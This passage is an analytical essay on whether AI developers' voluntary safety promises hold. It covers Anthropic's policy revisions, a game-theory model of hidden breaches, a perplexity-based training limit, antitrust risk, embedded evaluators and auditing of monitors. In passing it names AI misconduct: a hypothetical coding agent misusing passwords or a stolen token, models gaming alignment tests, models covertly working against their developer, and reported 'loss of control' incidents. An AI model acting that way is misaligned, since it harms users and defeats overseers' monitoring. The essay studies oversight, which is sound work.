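Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the charge of a broken promise depends mostly on what the company led people to expect. Mowshowitz collected some of the evidence. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted this could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them.

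Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it but should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed and pointed out that the exception in version 2.0 let Anthropic follow a rival across a threshold, while version 3.0 lets it cross first. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, conceded that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like".

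GovAI's reviewers disliked the change to Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. For future safeguards, the old policy started with strong requirements that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax. The new policy starts with weaker requirements, and Anthropic adds to them if rivals add to theirs or if it has a clear lead.

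GovAI thinks Anthropic's new policy makes it more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, because publishing a report that admits the danger would cause less of a scandal than breaking a promise to pause. But GovAI's reviewers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought the old policy gave a company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since doing so would mean an expensive pause. They preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a commitment it would not keep.

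The events of February fit both views. Anthropic was having trouble showing that a model was below a threshold, which is when the perverse incentive would be strongest, and it then replaced the threshold with a higher one. GovAI is probably right that openness was better than a strained argument that the model was still below the threshold. But outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company withdraws when it is close to having to keep it. Mowshowitz has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a training delay of at least six weeks, which is probably too short to settle the matter.

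### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy contains three commitments that apply only if competitors behave in a stated way.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead | That no competitor will soon have a comparable model |
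| Competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if necessary | That every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything | That the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor |

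Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models to know that it is in the lead, and benchmark scores cover only the models that rivals have released. The promise also lapses once Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead, and a company under commercial pressure can easily come to believe that a rival is catching up.

The promise to match careful competitors is even more fragile, because a single secretive developer can keep it from ever applying. Several developers have published no safety framework at all, and a rival's best argument for its safety may depend on confidential tests. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about a slowdown pledge that Anthropic offered in June on condition that every rival joined, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". Evidence about individual safeguards is easier to find because developers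 publish research on them, though they seldom publish what a safeguard costs to run. The commitment on individual safeguards also requires the least of Anthropic.

The two promises that could delay a model apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. It would consider the second condition met if progress was twice as fast as both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation was a plausible cause. METR found that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, which is close to this threshold. However, METR's baseline may differ from Anthropic's, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

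In Appendix A, Anthropic also makes no promise to delay if it is roughly level with its rivals and one of them is careless, which may be the most likely situation. The company concedes that it will often not have enough information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a poorly protected system. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

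The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's strict requirements then stay in force, because it needs evidence before it can relax them, whereas Anthropic is free to go ahead, because its promises to delay take effect only when there is evidence. OpenAI's version is better in this respect, and it resembles the exception that Anthropic gave up. OpenAI's condition is also easier to check, because releases are public.

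OpenAI's condition for relaxing its rules, that another developer has made a high-risk release without comparable safeguards, may also be easy to meet. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept most of its hacking skill after Moonshot changed its training data, and OpenAI could plausibly say this release qualifies. If OpenAI then relaxed its rules, another developer with a similar clause could cite that as a reason to relax its own.

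### A repeated game between two developers

The labs' position resembles a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. If the game is played once, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither raced than if both did. If the game is repeated, fear of losing the other's cooperation can keep each from racing. The example below uses invented payoffs, so it shows how secrecy affects a promise but does not estimate the chance that a real one will be kept.

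Two developers have promised to hold back. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 per period. If only one breaks it, that developer earns 5 and its rival earns less than 1. If both break it and race, each earns 1. Each developer keeps its promise until it discovers a breach, and then races for ever.

The discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a developer values the future. When d is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next period is worth 2.7 today. Keeping the promise for ever is therefore worth

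3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d).

Now suppose that a breach stays hidden for L periods. The developer that broke its promise earns 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every later one, which is worth

[5 × (1 − d^L) + 1 × d^L] / (1 − d).

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^L, or

d^L ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Periods before the rival finds out (L) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
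|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

For a developer with a d of 0.6, keeping the promise is worth 7.5. Breaking it is worth 6.5 if the rival finds out after one period, but about 10.3 if the rival finds out after three. Slower detection would therefore lead the same company, with the same values, to break a promise it would otherwise keep.

The value of d depends on both a developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next period. If a period is a month, patience alone would put d above 0.79, because no normal business values next month's money a fifth less than today's. But a perfectly patient developer that sees a one-in-four chance each period of the race ending for good has a d of 0.75. It would keep its promise if a breach would be discovered within two periods, and break it if discovery would take three. A belief that someone is about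 to win can therefore lead even patient companies to break their promises.

Real breaches could stay hidden for longer than that, because outsiders cannot see when a training run begins. Australia learned of the Medicare break-in about three months after it happened. If the rival never finds out about a breach, restraint fails at every d below 1.

Some of the model's simplifications make restraint look easier than it is. There are more than two serious developers, and each has to watch all the others. A lead in AI may compound, so the payoff for breaking a promise could grow over time instead of staying at 5. The players in the model never make mistakes, whereas a real company might mistake a rival's new training method for a breach and start racing. Mutual racing is also stable in this game at every value of d, so even very patient developers can get stuck in it.

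Other omissions work in the opposite direction. A developer that thinks a race might end in disaster for itself as well would value mutual racing at much less than 1. If that value were −3, with the other payoffs unchanged, the d needed to deter a breach hidden for three periods would fall from 0.79 to 0.63. The model also leaves out customers, employees and courts, any of whom might punish a breach. The payoffs exclude harm to the public, so both developers could be content with an outcome that was terrible for everyone else.

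### The "Race to the Top"

Competition might also strengthen safety promises, if companies compete for people who care about safety. Amodei founded Anthropic on this theory, which he calls the Race to the Top. In his November essay, he says that when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

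There is some good evidence that other companies follow when one adopts a safety measure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since added filters against biological misuse that resemble Anthropic's. On the day in September when Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Altman wrote that OpenAI would have them too, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Some of these companies might have acted anyway, because governments were also asking for frameworks, but Altman's same-day response is unlikely to be a coincidence.

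However, the practices that spread required fairly little of companies. A framework takes some staff time, and a filter uses computing power and annoys some customers. No rival made a promise to pause that matched Anthropic's original one and then kept it, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that the other leading companies had weakened their promises to pause as well. Anthropic reported in February that its thresholds had not produced the agreement about risks it had hoped for.

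The repeated game suggests why reputation might do less for promises that are expensive to keep. Suppose that a reputation for restraint brings in recruits and customers worth an extra 1 per period. Keeping the promise then yields 4, while secretly breaking it yields 6, because the developer keeps its good reputation until someone finds out. The condition becomes d^L ≥ (6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = 0.4, so for a breach hidden for three periods, reputation lowers the required d only from 0.79 to 0.74.

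Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a different objection. Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices, but by building leading models it also encourages them to build more powerful ones. He argues that the safety benefit doesn't justify this if the best practices in the industry are still inadequate. Amodei accepts part of the objection, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

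Amodei (2026) concluded in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the industry must improve its models more slowly as well as invest in safety. By November he thought that only a law could ensure that everyone complied, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei is the theory's main advocate, but he no longer relies on it to slow the race.

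### A shared limit

A rival can hardly detect a breach if nobody has agreed what counts as one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common standard. In September he wrote on OpenAI's website that the company would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that broader measures were necessary. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* reported that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared safety requirements backed by auditors, governments or international organisations.

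In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, Pachocki (2026) suggested using perplexity to measure such a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. A model that always narrowed the choice to two equally likely tokens would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. According to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026), this figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and powerful hacking and mathematical abilities appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

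Under his proposal, developers would commit not to go below an agreed figure until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that he named neither the first limit nor a starting date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reported that he also didn't specify who would verify that a company had met the milestone.

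Comparing the figures between companies is hard. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Two models could predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 9.1 units, and still have different averages. If one divides the passage into 10 tokens, its average error per token is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. If the other divides it into 13, its average is 0.70, which is at the edge of Pachocki's danger zone. Developers could fix this by measuring error per character, but they would also have to agree on a test passage that no model had seen in training.

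A deeper problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit just below GPT-4's figure would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the weakness and suggests combining perplexity with other measurements, but each extra measurement gives competitors one more thing to argue about.

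The proposal has already had one useful effect. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and Anthropic needs such evidence to judge whether it is in the lead. It would be more useful if other developers published theirs too. A company could misreport its figures, however, so a shared limit would make a breach easier to define but not necessarily quicker to discover.

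An older GovAI proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers pause after a failed test rather than at a limit set in advance. If one developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous abilities, that developer would pause certain work, and the others would be told and would pause related work too. The advantage is that a developer would no longer fall behind for honestly reporting a failure. In the voluntary version, though, only public pressure would make the others pause.

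### The antitrust problem

Rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say the companies reached this agreement largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

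The public statements look like weak evidence of an agreement. In the post that ETV Bharat quotes, Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to bring in independent evaluators, but he did not commit OpenAI to any speed, date or limit. The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement, but it mainly asked the government for help, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation.

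The suit is more worrying for what the companies might do next than for what they have already done. In the repeated game, restraint holds because the developers share a limit, watch each other for breaches and retaliate when they find one. A price-fixing cartel works in much the same way. So an agreement on Pachocki's limit would resemble the conspiracy alleged in the complaint more closely than anything the four executives wrote on 12 September does, even if its purpose were entirely different.

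Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin, according to the Los Angeles Times. He is right about work that each company can do alone, such as letting in evaluators or publishing test results, but a joint limit on training is riskier. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House Accord, whose signatories have already agreed to draw up standards together. The administration would be unlikely to sue companies for attending meetings it had encouraged, but the Accord does not exempt anyone from antitrust law, and private parties could still sue, as subscribers did in this case.

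## What makes a promise hold without an enforcer?

A developer can make its own promises harder to break without its rivals' agreement. It can word them precisely, publish evidence of how it keeps them, let outsiders check that evidence, give people inside the company the power to refuse, and make the promises harder to change. These measures raise the chance that somebody discovers a breach early, though they don't punish it. Early discovery also sustained restraint in the repeated game. The measures depend on one another, because an auditor can do little with a vague promise, and a precise promise does little good if the company can rewrite it overnight.

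### Precise wording

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The body of the policy was more specific, but nobody could tell from that sentence alone what would count as breaking it. The coding agent's developer might make a similar promise, to take appropriate measures promptly if the agent's use of passwords poses an unacceptable risk. An outsider could check this version instead:

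| Part of the promise | Vague wording | Wording an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unacceptable risk | The agent uses a password without authorisation at least once in 30,000 test tasks, which an outside tester chooses |
| Action | Appropriate measures | The developer ends unsupervised use, by customers and by its own staff |
| Deadline | Promptly | Within 24 hours of the result, which the tester publishes within 14 days |
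| Decider | The developer | The tester decides whether the agent failed, and a committee of independent directors decides when unsupervised use may resume |

The promise has to state how many tasks the test will include. If an agent misuses a password in one task out of 10,000 on average, its chance of completing *n* tasks without doing so is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. That chance is about 5% for 30,000 tasks but about 90% for 1,000. A developer that could choose the number of tasks afterwards would therefore nearly always pass.

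Anthropic's current policy is much more precise about procedure than about danger. The company must publish a Risk Report, its public account of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and the report must describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anyone can check whether the company meets these deadlines. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

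A company can also keep a precise promise without preventing the harm the promise was meant to prevent. The coding agent's developer could train the agent on tasks like the tester's until it passed, and the agent might still misuse passwords on a customer's unfamiliar system. Or the agent might instead use a stolen access token, which the promise does not mention. A promise about "unacceptable risk" would at least cover the token. A sensible policy probably needs both a general duty that covers cases nobody foresaw and a few exact rules that outsiders can check.

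### Visible evidence

Outsiders mostly see only the evidence a company volunteers, and Anthropic's Risk Reports are one of the more serious attempts to provide it regularly. Each report covers every model the company has released, plus any internal model it judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports because the model might sabotage its work or automate AI research. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

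The report must explain whether the benefits of these models justify their risks. It must also cover the company's record, including any departures from the safeguards described in its previous report, decisions to start using a risky model internally between reports, and safety goals it missed. If Anthropic determines that an internal model is significantly riskier in these ways than anything it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This requirement is valuable, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

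Since July 2026 the policy has also required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public version of a report, and the company aims to give a brief reason. Readers who can't see where text was removed may assume that a risk the report doesn't mention doesn't exist. The permitted reasons for redaction include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, and Anthropic says the list is not exhaustive.

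Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In November, California sued the company, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state may be counting differently and still has to prove its case, but the large gap between the totals suggests that a company's own list is a poor basis for judging how often its systems fail. Similarly, GovAI welcomed Anthropic's Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

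### Outside checking

Outsiders have tested AI models for years, but an embedded evaluator can also see how a company trains and monitors them and makes decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both invited such evaluators in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three are nonprofit or independent research groups that look for dangerous behaviour in models, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings.

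| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company computers, offices and internal tools, roughly as the company's own risk teams have; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and test results, which differ by assessor |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | A separate topic for each assessor |
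| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Limited; Apollo speaks mainly to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors write their own reports, but Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential material; Apollo and Transluce may explain how the cuts affect their conclusions |
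| Payment | METR takes none for its risk assessments | METR and Transluce take none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |

The difference in scope matters most for voluntary commitments. METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's practices, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported. OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. No assessor would therefore be responsible for noticing if the company quietly dropped a check it had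 promised.

OpenAI's arrangement also falls short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. Its staff have six weeks and a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, so the pilot may be a first step rather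 than a retreat.

Two of OpenAI's publication rules could hide the evidence readers most need. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it and report publicly if OpenAI declined. The rule that bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models is worse, because the break-ins of 2026 came largely from models in testing or internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, but the public won't see the withheld parts.

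Anthropic's better terms have not solved the problem of secrecy either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR sells no models. But METR thought much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would have been useful.

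METR's terms are not typical of Anthropic's evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, does narrower investigations and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during the talks. Evaluators who must negotiate for access are not in a strong position to set the terms.

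Access is of limited use to evaluators who don't have enough time. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and that they acknowledged these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An evaluator in this position partly trusts one AI system to explain what another has done.

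### Who pays the evaluators?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to go easy on it. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and free use of their models. But an unpaid reviewer still needs the company to invite it back, and a harsh report might make that less likely. As Reuters noted, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

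Unpaid work also limits how much checking can be done, since charities would have to fund all of it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That would pay for far more evaluators than the nonprofits can field. Accenture has enough other clients that it could survive losing Anthropic, but it will be evaluating its own business partner.

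Goodfire looks more like a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its work, and they will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI keeps its promises than it would from an audit.

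### Auditing a control and judging a model

An audit of controls compares what a company did with what it said it would do. Suppose the coding agent's developer says that its monitor catches at least 95% of unauthorised password use. An auditor adds 200 fake cases to the agent's logs, and the monitor flags 194 of them, or 97%, so the control passes. The auditor doesn't need to understand why the agent misbehaves to run this test.

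Judging whether the agent is safe enough to work unsupervised is much harder, and the auditor's 97% figure isn't enough to settle it. If the agent does a million tasks a month and misuses a password in one of every 10,000, the monitor would miss about three of the 100 misuses. Somebody must judge whether three a month is tolerable, whether real misuses look like the auditor's fakes, and whether the rate will stay the same after the next update or on a customer's unusual system.

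The external auditor in the White House Accord checks that controls work, which is easier than judging the models themselves. The National Law Review noted that banks and manufacturers already rely on independent testing of this kind, because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. Auditors can borrow those methods to check controls, but few methods exist for judging models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature where the danger is losing control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk which anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game the tests.

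Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure results mean much outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents working together. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

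Audits are still useful for checking whether a developer kept a specific promise, such as having a monitor watch every task. Cotra's argument is a reason to publish more of the underlying evidence, so that researchers can work out what a good safety judgement looks like. It is also a reason to be suspicious if a company presents a clean audit of its controls as proof that its model is safe.

### People inside who can say no

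Outside evaluators can report a problem but cannot stop a release. Someone inside the company needs the authority to refuse a release and some protection from the people who want to go ahead.

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts and handles reports that the company has broken its policy. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. After they decide, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the trust have to approve a Risk Report only when the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

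The trust has more power over the directors than over any particular model. It elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The safety policy also lets the trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report. But if the trustees objected to next week's release, nothing in the policy would let them block it, though they could ask for a review and, in time, replace directors. This may be enough to make executives listen, but both steps are slower than a release decision.

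Other companies could usefully copy one feature of OpenAI's pilot. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, directly if necessary, and the committee receives the complete findings. Managers therefore can't soften bad news before the directors hear it. It is unknown whether those directors, or the board committees that the Accord requires, would act on such news.

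Ordinary employees may be the best safeguard, since they are likely to know first if the coding agent's developer has stopped checking its work. Under its policy, Anthropic gives at least 200 employees the unredacted Risk Reports. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and have a choice of recipients. If the complaint concerns the safety officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, to protect the person from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. Anthropic says only that it "may" notify the public of a serious breach.

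A dispute at OpenAI shows how such protection can fail. In the autumn of 2026 the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

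Outsiders can't tell who is right, and the company may have had good grounds. But an employee deciding whether to talk to an evaluator can't tell either, and will probably keep quiet. Apollo's terms add to the risk. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That rule might protect trade secrets, but it would also expose a whistleblower to the company before they could explain their concerns.

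### Making a promise costly to change

A company can make its promises harder to rewrite by requiring more people to approve changes, showing the public exactly what changed, and setting goals that would be embarrassing to miss.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Many of the changes were clarifications or improvements, so the number of versions is not itself a problem, but the approval rule evidently does not slow changes much.

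Anthropic must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. A notice period would help a good deal. If a weaker rule applied only after 90 days, and never to a model already in training, a company could not relax a threshold just as one of its models was about to cross it.

Change logs work only if readers can find the changes that matter. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its main version history did not explicitly mention that the company had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level in advance. A marked-up copy linked from the same page did discuss the change, but a customer who read only the version history would have missed it. Anthropic said that the 2023 policy was outdated. A better log would list every weakened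 promise in one place, with the old wording next to the new.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company says these are "not hard commitments" but that it will openly grade its progress towards them. One goal is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Another is for the company's own testers to become better at getting round its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. Anthropic keeps past versions of the Roadmap online and must discuss any changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports.

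Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will act as a "forcing function", with public targets helping safety work win staff and money against more profitable projects. This is plausible, because a manager who needs fifty engineers has a stronger case if the company is about to publish a failing grade. But Anthropic sets the goals and does the grading, so it can pick goals it expects to meet. It promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal simply because it can't reach it. The bigger limitation for an unready system is that missing a Roadmap goal does not require the company to stop anything.

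### When Anthropic must accept outside review

Anthropic's policy has most of these features in some form, which makes its rule on outside review of Risk Reports a good test of how far they go. Review is mandatory only when a report meets two conditions at once:

| | Report not significantly redacted | Report significantly redacted |
|---|---|---|
| No highly capable model | Optional | Optional |
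| At least one highly capable model | Optional | Required |

The rule is fairly well reasoned, because a formal reviewer adds less when Anthropic publishes nearly everything and any researcher can review the report. The rule on redactions is also well designed. A report counts as significantly redacted if the public version omits so much that readers cannot meaningfully assess its conclusions. The safety officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that finding, so executives cannot stop the trust from making it.

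The other condition is much weaker. A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, which the company has found hard to define. In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady. There is an argument for this, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering a mandatory review. Other dangers don't count, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, or that could help someone build a biological weapon, with no outside reviewer unless the trust asked for one.

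Even a mandatory review may come too late to affect the decision. The chief executive and safety officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, and reviewers receive it within a week of them. Anthropic then asks the reviewers for public comments within 30 days. A reviewer who thought the decision was a terrible mistake might therefore say so about five weeks after it was made, and could not reverse it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier and may eventually require this.

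The policy also provides for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. The policy explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes" from this audit.

Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. METR has reviewed several of its Risk Reports over the past year, and SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. But the policy lets Anthropic skip such a review next time unless the trust requests one or the report meets both conditions.

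## What happened when other fields relied on voluntary rules?

Chemical companies, nuclear utilities, biologists and governments all made safety promises that nobody could directly enforce, decades before AI developers did. The chemical industry's record is the easiest to measure. US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions, whereas AI developers file no comparable reports. Outsiders can use the emissions reports to compare chemical companies that made the promise with those that didn't.

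### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies suffered too, since polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. Canada's chemical makers launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, and the main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it at the end of the decade. The association required all its members to take part, but companies could choose whether to join the association.

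The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. A board member of the industry association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another. AI developers who want to hold each other to a promise face the same problem.

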